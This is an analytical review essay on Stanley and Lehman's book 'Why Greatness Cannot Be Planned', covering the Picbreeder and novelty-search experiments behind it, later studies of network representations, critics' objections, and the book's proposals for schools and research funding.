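# "Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned" by Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman: its argument, its evidence and its bearing on AI

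## The experiments behind the book: Picbreeder and novelty search

*Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned: The Myth of the Objective* (2015) is a short book by the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman. It argues that people rarely reach ambitious goals by aiming straight at them, because the steps that lead there do not resemble the goal. Stanley and Lehman did the work behind the book in the same research group at the University of Central Florida, where they developed an algorithm called novelty search. Stanley had earlier helped to invent NEAT, an algorithm that evolves neural networks. Their results come from pictures on a website, simulated robots in mazes and a pair of simulated legs, and the book applies them to schools, science and innovation in general.

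### Evolutionary search and its dead ends

An evolutionary algorithm breeds solutions to a problem roughly as a farmer breeds livestock. It starts with a population of random candidates, such as a few hundred small neural networks that each steer a simulated robot. It tests and scores every candidate, and the high scorers become parents. Their offspring are copies with small random changes, and sometimes combine parts of two parents. The cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of generations. The scoring rule is called the fitness function. It usually measures how close a candidate has come to an objective, meaning a target not yet reached. For a robot in a maze, the measure could be the distance left to the exit.

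This works as long as small gains in score lead to the goal, but often they do not. A robot that heads straight for the exit may end up in a cul-de-sac a few steps away from it, with a wall in between. From there every small change in behaviour lowers the score, so the algorithm discards the changes and the population gets stuck. A problem is deceptive when its fitness function draws the search into such dead ends. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate deception with the finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder the more one pulls. Escaping it starts with pushing the fingers together, which looks like a step away from freedom. For their purposes, a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. Nearly every hard problem fits this broad definition, and they acknowledge that earlier researchers used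 the word more narrowly.

As remedies, engineers could reward diversity in the population alongside fitness, or break the task into graded lessons. But graded lessons require someone to know the stepping stones (the discoveries that make later ones possible) in advance, and nobody knows them for an ambitious objective.

### Picbreeder and the Skull

Picbreeder was a website, opened in August 2007, where the public bred pictures. As Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) describe in *Picbreeder*, a visitor saw 15 small images, picked one or more that appealed, and pressed a button to breed 15 new images from them. The visitor repeated this until satisfied, then published the result. Visitors, rather than a fitness function, chose which images would breed.

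A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network of mathematical functions such as sines and bell curves, draws each picture. For every pixel, the network takes the coordinates x and y and the distance d from the centre, and outputs a colour or a shade of grey. A bell curve has the same value at x and −x, so it makes the left half of a picture mirror the right, while a sine wave makes a pattern repeat. Mutation changes the network rather than the pixels. It alters the strength of a connection or occasionally adds a connection or function, so networks start small and grow. Few of the possible pictures are interesting. When Secretan and colleagues generated images from CPPNs bred by random selection, they got structured patterns that resembled nothing familiar.

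A single person tires of this kind of breeding after 10 to 20 generations. Picbreeder overcame this limit by letting anyone branch from a published image and continue breeding it, while the original stayed in the archive. By August 2010 the site held more than 7,500 images. A typical session lasted about 20 generations, but the average published image had 151 generations of ancestry, from nearly ten earlier sessions.

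Picbreeder's best-known product is a grey, slightly lopsided skull. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) traced it back through 74 generations to ancestors that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users had kept those images because they liked them, with no skull in mind. The later part of the lineage is less surprising, because left-right symmetry appeared early and a face with eyes and a mouth came before anything like a skull, as Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) point out in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*.

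Stanley had a similar experience as a user. In his lecture slides, *The Picbreeder Experiment*, he recounts branching from another user's alien face, hoping to get more alien faces. The eyes moved down and became wheels, turning the image into a car. He concludes that the stepping stones "almost never resemble the final product". The site's ratings give more mixed evidence on whether users could tell in advance which images would lead to good ones. According to Secretan and colleagues' figures, about 37 per cent of the top-rated images had a top-rated parent, though only about a tenth of the archive was top-rated. Ratings were therefore a useful guide, but a user who branched only from top-rated images would still have missed most of the best ones.

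### How novelty search works

Unlike Picbreeder, novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley first described in 2008, doesn't need people. It replaces only the fitness function of an evolutionary algorithm, scoring each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from what the search has already produced.

The researcher first decides what counts as behaviour and writes it as a list of numbers. For the maze robot, Lehman and Stanley used only the two coordinates of the spot where it stopped. The algorithm runs each candidate, notes its behaviour, and compares it with the behaviours of the current population and with an archive of earlier ones that were unusual when they appeared. The score is the average distance to the k nearest of these:

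ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new behaviour, μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours, and the researcher chooses k. If ρ(x) exceeds a set threshold, the behaviour enters the archive. The candidates with the highest scores reproduce. The program checks whether any robot has reached the exit only to determine when to stop.

Suppose the exit lies at (0, 10) and three earlier robots stopped at (0, 8), (1, 8) and (−1, 8), all just short of it. Candidate A stops at (0, 8.5) and candidate B at (6, 2). With k = 3 and the squared distance that Lehman and Stanley used in the maze, the sums are:

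- A: (0.25 + 1.25 + 1.25) / 3 ≈ 0.92
- B: (72 + 61 + 85) / 3 ≈ 72.7

A is 1.5 from the exit and B is 10 away, so a fitness function based on distance would breed from A. Novelty search would breed from B. If a wall stands between A's position at (0, 8.5) and the exit, A's descendants will keep bumping into it, while B has reached a part of the maze that may have a way round. Once a few robots have stopped near B's position at (6, 2), that area is crowded too, and the novelty score there falls.

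### What novelty search achieved, and where it failed

Lehman and Stanley compared the two kinds of selection on two mazes, using NEAT with the same settings throughout. They ran each method 40 times per maze, along with a control that selected at random. On the medium maze both methods succeeded in every run, but novelty search took an average of 18,274 robot trials and fitness took 56,334. Random selection succeeded in 21 of 40 runs. On the hard maze, robots had to pass through regions much further from the exit before they could reach it. Novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs there, while selecting robots for their closeness to the exit succeeded in only 3, no better than random selection, which succeeded in 4.

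The walking task was harder. A two-legged simulated robot had 15 seconds to get as far as it could, and novelty search compared robots by the position of their centre of mass at each second. Across 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for fitness-based search. The longest walk was 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 with fitness-based search. More than two-fifths of the fitness-based runs ended in gaits of fewer than four steps, which gain a little distance immediately but cannot improve into walking.

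Novelty search can find the exit without aiming for it largely because the maze is enclosed. Robots can stop in only so many places, so a search that keeps rewarding new stopping points will eventually reach the exit. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two of the hard maze's outer walls, which let robots wander into empty space and keep stopping somewhere new without learning to get around corners. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs and fitness-based search in 2, a difference that is not statistically significant.

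The choice of behaviour description also matters, and it can draw on the researcher's knowledge of the task. Describing behaviour by where the robot stops suits a task that requires it to stop in a particular place. When Lehman and Stanley described behaviour only by distance from the exit, so that robots on opposite sides of it counted as alike, success on the hard maze dropped to 11 runs of 40. Other changes did little harm. Novelty search still worked with a description of 400 numbers, which recorded the robot's position 200 times along its route, and with a grid so coarse that it distinguished only 16 places, though the grid made it take about three times as long. Another analysis from 2011, *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, examines this mapping from network to behaviour and describes the reasons for the method's success as still "poorly understood".

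Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than search with an objective. They expect it to struggle on tasks where nothing limits the possible behaviours, such as pattern classification, and suggest using novelty search to find a rough solution and then search with an objective to refine it.

Velez and Clune (2014) tested whether networks bred for novelty could cope with an unfamiliar maze in *Novelty search creates robots with general skills for exploration*. They took networks that novelty search had produced on the hard maze and measured how they explored a new one on arrival. The results, as the title indicates, favoured novelty search.

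### Turning the pictures into targets

Whereas the maze experimenters fixed the goal beforehand, Woolley and Stanley took six images that Picbreeder users had already made and set them as objectives for the same algorithm and kind of network. A fitness function replaced the human user, comparing each candidate with the target pixel by pixel. The researchers ran the search 20 times for each image, for up to 30,000 generations, with a population of 150 where Picbreeder had shown 15. A run succeeded if the average error fell below about 6 per cent.

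| Target | Successful runs (of 20) | Generations on Picbreeder | Mean generations as a target | Functions in the original network | Mean functions as a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 1 | 3,774 | 6 | 19.5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 12 | 3,500 | 7 | 20.3 |
| Eye | 1 | 12 | 4,840 | 10 | 18 |
| Warp | 0 | 5 | none | 9 | none |
| Butterfly | 0 | 90 | none | 25 | none |
| Skull | 0 | 74 | none | 23 | none |

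A simpler fault, such as a broken fitness function, is unlikely. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct network for the Simple image and left only its five connection strengths to evolve, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They blame deception. The first seven or so generations of the original Eye look nothing like an eye, so selecting for similarity to the finished picture would have eliminated them, and a more accurate measure of similarity would have done so more reliably.

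The comparison was unfair, however, because Woolley and Stanley chose the targets after users had found them. The automated runs had to reach one particular image, while users could have settled on any of thousands that appealed to them. Similarly, the order produced by shuffling a pack of cards will almost certainly never turn up again, but that doesn't make shuffling a good way to obtain a chosen order. The figures for raw effort are misleading for the same reason. A failed run went through 4.5 million candidates, compared with 1,110 for the Skull (74 generations of 15), but the smaller figure counts only the lineage that happened to end in a skull. Picbreeder's users together had bred more than 140,000 generations, or about two million images. In a footnote, Woolley and Stanley say that a person who tried to breed the Skull again from scratch would find it "virtually impossible".

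They anticipated the objection, writing that "we could dismiss the skull" but would then have to account for the car, the dolphin, the penguin and the rest. They think the result to explain is that Picbreeder kept producing recognisable things from a space that contains almost none, and they note that natural evolution has never produced the same organism twice either. This is a good defence of Picbreeder, but it changes the test from reaching a goal to producing a variety of good things. The evidence about reaching a goal is still the mazes and the walker. The experiment establishes a narrower point, that resemblance to the finished picture is a poor guide to breeding it, even for the Warp, which had taken users five generations.

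Woolley and Stanley thought the successful runs were in a way more worrying than the failures, because they produced networks two to four times the size of the originals. They attribute the bloat to piecemeal improvement, in which each small gain in resemblance adds more structure. Part of it may simply come from the number of generations, since NEAT enlarges networks over time and the network behind an image from generation 1 has had no time to grow.

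### Inside the Skull

Kumar and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, compared networks of the same size, so size could not explain any difference between them. They rearranged the Skull's network into regular layers, which left its picture unchanged, then wiped the connection strengths and trained the network to reproduce the Skull by gradient descent. This standard method of training neural networks repeatedly adjusts all the connections slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The trained network produced an effectively identical picture, but gradient descent failed on the original, unlayered network. An objective can therefore lead to the Skull, given a different algorithm and a network whose shape came from the original discovery.

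The two networks are organised differently inside. Kumar and colleagues changed one connection at a time and redrew the picture. In the Picbreeder network, one connection opens and closes the mouth and another makes an eye wink, while the picture remains a skull. In the trained copy, any such change smears the picture. They call the copy's organisation a "fractured entangled representation": fractured because the network computes one idea, such as the symmetry of a face, separately in several places, and entangled because changing one feature also changes others that ought to vary independently. In *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017), Huizinga, Stanley and Clune had already found that Picbreeder's networks were more modular than expected by chance, and that the better-organised ones tended to leave more descendants.

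The cause is less clear. The Picbreeder network had no fixed target, but it also grew from a small network, and people who liked symmetry chose its ancestors. Kumar and colleagues say they do not know how much NEAT's gradual growth contributes, and that gradient descent need not always produce this disorder. They also hypothesize that large language models have the same disorder, citing examples such as GPT-3 adding up pencils correctly but chickens incorrectly.

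### Picbreeder without people

In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. Most runs used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session the model viewed 100 images from the shared archive, branched from one or started afresh, selected parents for 20 generations and published a picture with a title. Fresh copies of the model rated the archive from 1 to 5. The researchers instructed the model to evolve images resembling familiar real-world objects, though they describe the agents as having no explicit objective. That goal is less specific than evolving the Skull, but it is still more of a target than Picbreeder gave its users.

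One of these runs, which used a smaller Gemini model, produced its own skull image. Changing a single connection usually left the image recognizable as a skull, unlike in the copy that Kumar and colleagues had trained. However, no single connection neatly controlled the mouth or an eye.

Earle and colleagues scored whole archives on four measures. Visual coverage measures how widely the images spread out, and semantic coverage does the same for one-sentence captions of them. Higher scores on both mean more diversity. Semantic recall is meant to measure how well the archive depicts 1,824 common objects. Earle and colleagues define it as a sum of distances, which would make lower scores better, but they rank higher scores as better throughout. Tree balance measures how evenly the lineages branch. Random choice maximises it, so a high score does not in itself mean a better archive.

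| Who selects | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| One agent | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| 1,000 agents | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

The 1,000 agents are all the same model and differ only in a line of personality at the start of their instructions, such as a fondness for the smell of campfire smoke. A single agent made more recognisable pictures than random choice did, but its archive was hardly more diverse and often held dozens of near-copies of one form. Using a thousand personalities raised the coverage scores to about the human level. The semantic score overstates the diversity of those archives, because 10 to 20 per cent of their contents were fine, unreadable patterns that count as diverse when a model writes the captions.

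The agents kept repeating themselves even with more memory. When they could see their last ten steps, diversity fell below that of random choice, and several runs filled up with near-photographic images of soda cans seen from above. On their project page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), Earle and colleagues replay one such run, an archive of 3,123 images. Every picture on the run's top-rated list shows the lid of a soda can, and the model gave each one a perfect 5.

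## The 2015 book's argument and its critics

### From a computing result to a general claim

Springer published Stanley and Lehman's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a 141-page book for both novices and specialists, in May 2015. Lehman had been Stanley's doctoral student. Shortly before the book came out, Stanley's university, UCF, published a profile of him, *Dr. Ken Stanley and the Myth of the Objective* (2015), in which he traces the book's ideas to computing results like those from the mazes.

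The book has 11 chapters. The first, "Questioning Objectives", states the thesis, and the second, "Victory for the Aimless", discusses careers and companies. The next chapters cover Picbreeder, deception and novelty search, and later ones apply the results to schools, science and innovation. The last two are case studies of natural evolution and of AI research.

The book soon found readers outside computer science. The Santa Fe Institute's *Evolution of digital images offers insights into creativity and inspiration* (2015) reports that the journalist Christie Aschwanden drew on Picbreeder for a FiveThirtyEight article about creative work that July. The mathematician Reuben Hersh welcomed the book the same month in *Novelty Wins, “Straight Toward Objective” Loses!* (2015), and saw in it quantitative support for scientists who want to follow what interests them. Eleven years later, the blogger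 kingcnut's essay on the book, *Review Essay*, won an honourable mention in a book review contest.

### The argument in steps

Without its examples, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Discovery is a search through a space of possibilities. Whoever paints a new picture or invents a machine has found it among all possible pictures or machines.
2. The way to anything ambitious leads over stepping stones, and these seldom resemble what they lead to.
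3. A measure of closeness to the objective rewards resemblance to it.
4. So for an ambitious objective the measure misleads: it scores the necessary stepping stones badly, and the searcher discards them.
5. Novel or interesting things tend to make further things possible.
6. Therefore people reach great things more readily by collecting what is novel or interesting than by pursuing an ambitious objective.

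The weak form of the conclusion is that a search without an objective will turn up valuable things, though nobody can say which. The strong form, in a passage that Hersh quotes, is that "the greatest achievements become less likely when they are made objectives". The strong form also assumes that people with an objective can steer only by how close they seem to be to it, which is false at least in a maze. Jim Rutt, interviewing Stanley in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 130*, pointed out that a simple old procedure, Trémaux's algorithm, gets through any maze by marking the passages already taken and turning back at places already visited. A commenter on LessWrong's *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* suggested A*, a route-finding method that adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance left. It keeps other routes in reserve, so it can back out of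 a dead end while still heading for a goal.

Stanley replied to Rutt that the maze is only a metaphor. Trémaux's algorithm works because its user knows how mazes are built. But someone looking for a cure or a new kind of machine faces a space with perhaps a million dimensions and knows little about its layout. The reply is fair, but it limits the book's argument to searches where people know too little to do better than follow a crude score.

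The book does not promise that novelty search will reach a chosen goal either. FoAM's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a page of reading notes, includes an extract about a further test on hundreds of randomly generated mazes. As the mazes grew more complicated, both novelty search and search with an objective began to fail, but search with an objective declined much faster. Stanley and Lehman also cite the No Free Lunch theorem, published by David Wolpert and William Macready in 1997, which shows that no search method is best across all possible problems, since a method that gains on some must lose on others. They conclude that nothing can reliably reach a particular ambitious target, and that a searcher should behave like a treasure hunter who takes whatever turns up.

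### Vacuum tubes and the computer

The book's main historical example is the vacuum tube, which controls an electric current passing through a vacuum. Early tubes served as detectors in radio receivers, as kingcnut explains. A radio signal arrives as a current that rapidly reverses direction, and the tube turned it into a direct current that could register as a signal. ENIAC, the first general-purpose programmable computer, later used more than 18,000 tubes.

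Suppose that in 1900 a patron had wanted a computer and had paid inventors according to how well their devices calculated. The patron would have rewarded a better adding machine but not a radio detector, and would have had no reason to fund the research on electricity and radio that produced the vacuum tubes ENIAC needed. In the podcast, Stanley argues that if the cleverest people of 5,000 years ago had gathered to build a computer, they would have failed, and would also have given up whatever their own curiosity might have led them to discover.

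Rutt objected that there were other routes to computation. The engineer Vannevar Bush built analogue computers from gears and axles, and others built digital ones from electromechanical relays. Stanley replied that almost any route would have looked counter-intuitive in advance. Relays fit this reply, because engineers first developed them for telegraphy. Bush's machines fit it less well, since earlier geared calculators already did a simpler version of the same job.

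The people who improved the vacuum tube had an objective of their own, which was to receive radio signals. Engineers likewise made the magnetron, another tube, for radar, and it led to the microwave oven after Percy Spencer noticed a chocolate bar melting in his pocket. In both cases one group's objective became another group's stepping stone. Stanley and Lehman grant that the members of a group may each have an objective, but say that the group as a whole has none because those objectives differ. This argument supports a society in which people pursue many different aims, but it gives the individual radio engineer no reason to stop trying to build a better radio.

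### Modest objectives, and exploring without wandering

By about 1940, Rutt observed, a computer was only a few steps away, and wartime engineers set out to build one. The book exempts such modest objectives from its argument, meaning those that are only a stepping stone away, in its metaphor, or whose steps are already known. A person who wants lunch should go to the refrigerator, and a company can plan its next software upgrade. Stanley calls this exemption an important concession and says that without it the thesis would be the work of a crank. His examples of ambitious objectives are curing cancer and creating AI, because nobody knows what steps lead to them.

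Stanley and Lehman also argue that a search without an ambitious objective need not be aimless. The searcher can compare each find with past ones, rather than with a future goal, to judge whether it is really new. They expect such a search to move from simple things to complex ones, because the simple ones run out. Stanley imagines a robot in a closed room that must keep doing something new. It can crash into each wall once, but after that it has to learn what a door is and how to open it, so it learns about its surroundings without being told to. This illustration depends largely on the walls limiting what the robot can do, as the maze experiments did.

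The book argues that people have a better guide than novelty alone, which is interestingness, the judgement that something is worth exploring for its own sake. Stanley says that nearly everything interesting is novel but much that is novel is dull, so programs used novelty as a substitute because they had no formula for interestingness. He thinks a specialist's sense of what is interesting deserves trust even when no measurement supports it, because it rests on years of training. He also acknowledges that exploration may lead nowhere, so it suits people who can risk failure and is not the way to get into graduate school.

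### Evolution without a target

The tenth chapter applies the book's argument to natural evolution, which produced flight and human intelligence without aiming at either. Stanley and Lehman treat survival and reproduction as a constraint, whereas on the usual view natural selection works like the fitness function of an evolutionary algorithm and pushes organisms to get ever better at both. The first cells could already reproduce, so if that had been the goal, evolution would have achieved it at the start. Bacteria still reproduce well, so something else has to explain why later organisms do it in such complicated ways.

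Stanley and Lehman argue that evolution keeps whatever can reproduce and so accumulates different ways of living. Smus's reading notes, also titled *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, list the processes they rely on. In genetic drift, traits that don't affect survival change by chance. In exaptation, a feature that evolved for one use acquires another, as feathers kept dinosaurs warm before they helped anything fly. An organism that finds a new niche escapes some of its competitors and may open further niches for others. Once the simple ways of living are taken, new ones tend to be more complex, a point the book borrows from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould. Stanley and Lehman give competition a smaller role because it makes a population converge on the best existing design. They also built this view of evolution into an algorithm, minimal criteria novelty search, which rewards novelty only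 among candidates that meet a set of basic requirements.

Anyone selecting for intelligence would have gone wrong early, because no intelligence test would have picked out the flatworm-like ancestor that gave us bodies with matching left and right sides. Harold de Vladar, who works on evolutionary biology, welcomed the chapter because he thinks evolutionary theory largely assumes that evolution optimises towards an objective.

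The reinterpretation is convincing about final goals and weaker about selection. An organism either meets a constraint or fails it, but natural selection also works by degrees. A bird that raises five chicks leaves more descendants than one that raises two, though both have reproduced. Over many generations, such differences can improve an eye or a wing step by step, which is much like climbing towards a higher score. Evolution therefore shows that a process can produce remarkable things without a distant target, but it doesn't show that a process can do so without a local measure of better and worse.

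### Vague goals and known algorithms

Aaron Hertzmann, a computer scientist at Adobe who also paints, thinks the book mistakes having a vague goal for having no goal. In *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting* (2022), he argues that Elvis Presley and his band were trying to record a good song when they came up with Presley's signature sound, which the book presents as the result of playing around in the studio with no objective. He finds the same pattern in the documentary *Get Back*, where Paul McCartney improvises on the guitar until the start of a song emerges. The Beatles wanted to write a good song from the beginning, and only later considered making this one a protest song about immigration policy. When Hertzmann tried to paint a realistic watercolour of a building in Oxford, it went badly, so he added ink outlines and ended up with a picture he liked in a style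 he had not intended.

The best reply to Hertzmann is that "a good song" is not an objective in the book's sense, because nobody can measure how far a half-finished jam is from being one. The band can use it to recognise success but not to choose a direction, which is close to what Stanley and Lehman mean by interestingness. The two sides agree on most of what happened in the studio. Hertzmann's point still counts against the book's advice to have "no objective at all", since a band that did not care whether its songs were good would have had no reason to keep one take over another.

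He also doubts that novelty search is a distinct kind of algorithm. When used to find a path, he says, it is essentially a variant of the rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), a goal-directed method from 1998. An RRT grows a branching set of paths from the starting point. It repeatedly picks a random location and extends the nearest branch a little way towards it, so the tree spreads quickly into empty areas until it reaches the goal. The resemblance is close in a maze, though one difference is that an RRT needs a way of moving from one place towards another, whereas novelty search changes a robot's neural network without predicting where the change will take the robot. Even so, the comparison suggests that the maze results are better evidence for exploring widely than for giving up goals, since engineers were already exploring widely to reach a goal.

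A related objection is that maximising novelty is itself an objective. It is one in the programmer's sense, since the algorithm maximises a score. Stanley and Lehman use the word to mean a fixed destination. They answer that novelty search has none, because its score isn't tied to any particular destination and keeps changing as the search goes on. This answers the charge of contradiction, though Hertzmann still finds it hard to turn the distinction into an algorithm that is not a form of optimisation.

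### From toy models to society

De Vladar tested the Picbreeder claim himself before reviewing the book for the journal *Leonardo*. In his review, he says he set out to breed a flower and refused to be distracted by any other image that caught his eye. After more than two hundred clicks he had no flower and gave up out of boredom. He took this as a good illustration of the book's central point. But this was a single attempt, and it does not show that he would have found a flower by following his whims.

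Robert Lucky's column about the book, *Planning for greatness* (IEEE Spectrum, 2016), retells Picbreeder's best-known story, the car, in a way that shows a limit of the second premise. A user may find a car by breeding from someone else's image that "happens to look a little like a car", although its maker had something different in mind. In this version, the resemblance helped only the second user, who was by then close enough to a car to see what the image might become.

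De Vladar's main complaint is that the book is "largely one-sided" and stretches a very simple computer model to cover big social questions. Smus has a similar difficulty with the step from mazes, pictures and simulated walkers to something as all-encompassing as evolution. Stanley and Lehman's best defence is that the experiments illustrate a general claim rather than model society as a large maze. They claim that objectives fail because the stepping stones in any complex space look unlike the goal. On this defence, the experiments show that the problem can occur, but historical evidence is needed to show how often it does, so the book's case about society rests on its anecdotes.

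### The explorations that led nowhere

Most of these anecdotes end well. Johnny Depp wanted to be a musician and became an actor. Nintendo made playing cards, then tried taxis, short-stay hotels and instant rice before an extendable toy hand sold well enough to turn it into a toy company. The book also cites a study in which nearly two-thirds of adults attributed some aspect of their career choice to serendipity. It gives no examples of musicians who drifted into acting and failed, or of companies that went bankrupt after moving into unrelated businesses.

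The omission matters because the share of great successes that came from exploration differs from the share of explorations that succeed. Suppose 1,000 people explore freely and 10 of them make a great discovery, while 20 people pursue a plan and 5 of them do. Explorers made two-thirds of the great discoveries, even though each had only a 1 per cent chance of making one, compared with 25 per cent for each planner. These figures are invented, but a collection of success stories cannot rule them out.

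Part of the argument still holds. The second premise is about how successful inventions came about, so it makes sense to test it by studying successful inventions, provided that whoever picks them doesn't know their histories. The maze experiments do count failures, and novelty search came out far ahead on the hard maze. Stanley also acknowledges that exploration may not succeed. But the anecdotes cannot establish that exploration is the better bet for a person, a company or a government with a limited budget.

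### Telling modest from ambitious beforehand

De Vladar also finds the thesis hard to refute. Every achievement had stepping stones, so a defender can always point to some that nobody planned. And when a planned attempt fails, nobody can show that a better plan would have worked. He still believes Stanley and Lehman are "largely right".

The exemption for modest objectives makes this problem much worse, as the Moon landing shows. On 25 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the decade was out. According to *John F. Kennedy’s Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today*, in Issues in Science and Technology, he approved an immediate 89 per cent increase in NASA's budget and another 101 per cent the next year, which together nearly quadrupled it. Astronauts landed in 1969, within the deadline, and this looks like greatness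 that somebody planned. The space race also produced stepping stones to other things, and the book itself credits it with cochlear implants and memory foam mattresses.

Kingcnut defends the book by classing the moon landing as a modest objective. NASA faced serious unknowns, but engineers could break much of the task into problems they knew how to work on. They could not have done so in 1865, when Jules Verne imagined firing people into space from a giant cannon. The distinction is sensible, but kingcnut draws it with the outcome already known. If Apollo had failed, kingcnut could just as easily have pointed to its unknowns and called the goal ambitious and deceptive. No planned project can count against the book's thesis if its goal is classed as modest when it succeeds and ambitious when it fails.

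The book's definition of deception has the same weakness. Stanley says that a hard problem must be deceptive, or it would not be hard. The claim that objectives fail on hard problems is then true by definition, and it doesn't help anyone tell which problems are hard before trying them.

The book offers two tests that could be applied in advance to decide whether an objective is modest, and they give different results for Apollo. The first counts an objective as modest if it is one stepping stone away. By that test the Moon landing was ambitious, since no American had yet orbited the Earth when Kennedy spoke, and it is a counterexample to the book's thesis. If an objective is instead modest when people can identify the intermediate steps, the landing was arguably modest. But so are many large government-funded projects, and the thesis then covers only goals that nobody knows how to break into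 parts. Smus notes a similar gap for inventions such as flying machines, which people could picture long before they knew how to build them.

In a fair test, specialists would list the steps to a goal before the work begins and mark those that nobody knows how to take. If the thesis is right, projects with many such steps will rarely succeed by measuring their progress towards the goal, and equally well-funded exploration will produce more of value. Stanley made a start by naming curing cancer and creating AI as examples before he knew how either would turn out.

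## The book's proposals for schools, research funding and AI research

### Schools and test scores

Stanley and Lehman object to governments using test scores to steer a school system, rewarding teachers and schools when scores rise and punishing them when scores fall. They do not object to testing what pupils know. Nobody knows the steps to a much better school system, so by the book's reasoning a rising score is a poor guide to them. They add, in passages reproduced in FoAM's reading notes, that a more accurate test would not solve the problem. Woolley and Stanley had reached the same conclusion about the Eye on Picbreeder.

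The chapter also relies on Campbell's law, a principle from social science that the more a number counts in social decisions, the more people corrupt it. The book's example is a bounty that the British government in India paid for dead snakes, which led people to breed cobras for the money. The breeders cheated, which is a different problem from deception, where real progress on a measure leads to a dead end, as it did for the robot in the cul-de-sac. A school can have both problems, and stricter inspection might catch the cheating but would not fix the dead end. The maze and picture experiments don't support this part of the chapter, which needs evidence from real institutions.

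Stanley and Lehman would replace assessment in schools with "a giant treasure hunt for the best approaches", in which teachers try different methods and show them to one another, much as Picbreeder's users published images for others to build on. They cite Finland, where primary teachers have more autonomy and pupils sit no standardised tests. Their source is a study of Finland's success in PISA, which is itself a standardised test. This is largely consistent with their argument, because PISA tests only a sample of pupils and no school is rewarded or punished for the result. But Finland differs from other countries in many ways, so its scores alone cannot show that the lack of tests helped.

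The book exempts modest objectives from its argument, and that exemption matters more for schools than the chapter's tone suggests. Teachers know the steps that lead to reading and long division, so the argument doesn't rule out testing either skill. De Vladar found the book's criticism of schools and science valid but its solutions "a bit simplistic".

### What a review panel rewards

Governments allocate most public research money through peer review. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of life-science research, two to five specialists study each application closely. A panel of about twenty then discusses it, and the members score it from 1 (best) to 9. The NIH averages the scores and funds the best-scoring projects first until the money runs out, departing from that order about 5 per cent of the time.

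Suppose ten reviewers score two proposals on a scale where 1 is best. All ten give proposal A a 3, while five give proposal B a 1 and five give it a 6. A wins with an average of 3 against B's 3.5, even though half the panel thought B was exceptional and nobody thought A was. Stanley and Lehman object to this outcome because they think unanimous approval may only mean that a proposal repeats what everyone already believes, while radical disagreement among experts is a sign that "something interesting is happening". They want funders to use some of their money, but explicitly not all of it, to reward disagreement.

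They also reject expected importance as a criterion, since the stepping stones to an important discovery may look unimportant. Stanley developed the related complaint about deliverables in a 2025 Lux Capital interview, *The future of science in an age of spending cuts*. He objects that funders ask applicants what benefits their work will bring, a question nobody can answer honestly about unexplored territory. He compares this to asking settlers what they will find out west before anyone has been there. He says applicants respond by playing safe, and he repeats an academic joke that researchers propose what the panel wants and later do what they wanted to do.

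A theoretical paper, *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021), supports part of this complaint. A scientist with a hunch that others don't share can benefit from it when reviewers judge finished work, because the result will surprise them. When reviewers judge a proposal, they can rely only on their own expectations, so the hunch does little to help the scientist.

### Do divided reviewers spot better research?

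*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (Barnett, Glisson and Gallo, 2018) tested the idea directly on 227 successful biomedical applications, from 2,063 that the American Institute of Biological Sciences received between 1999 and 2006. A typical panel had ten reviewers, who scored from 1 (best) to 5. The researchers counted citations to the papers each project produced, adjusting for field and year. Projects with better average scores earned more citations, and those with the very best scores earned about twice the norm. Disagreement among the reviewers did not predict citations. If disagreement had been a sign of risky research, the divisive projects should have included more failures and more great successes, but their citations varied slightly less than those of other projects.

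This is evidence against simply funding proposals that divide the panel. It is weaker evidence against the book, because the sample contains only funded projects. A proposal with one passionate supporter on a lukewarm panel would have had too poor an average to be funded. Among the funded projects, the spread of scores correlated strongly with the worst score (0.80) and hardly at all with the best (0.05). The disagreement therefore came mostly from critics of proposals that their colleagues liked, whereas the book is concerned with enthusiasts whom their colleagues outvote.

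The success of the average score also calls for some caution. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, an analysis of the same 227 projects, found wide differences in citations between projects with similar scores. Many larger studies that Barnett and colleagues review found a weak link or none. Citations are also a narrow measure of success. Douglas (2026) complains that publications and citations do not reflect value to society, and that funders have done very little to evaluate their systems by public benefits such as better health.

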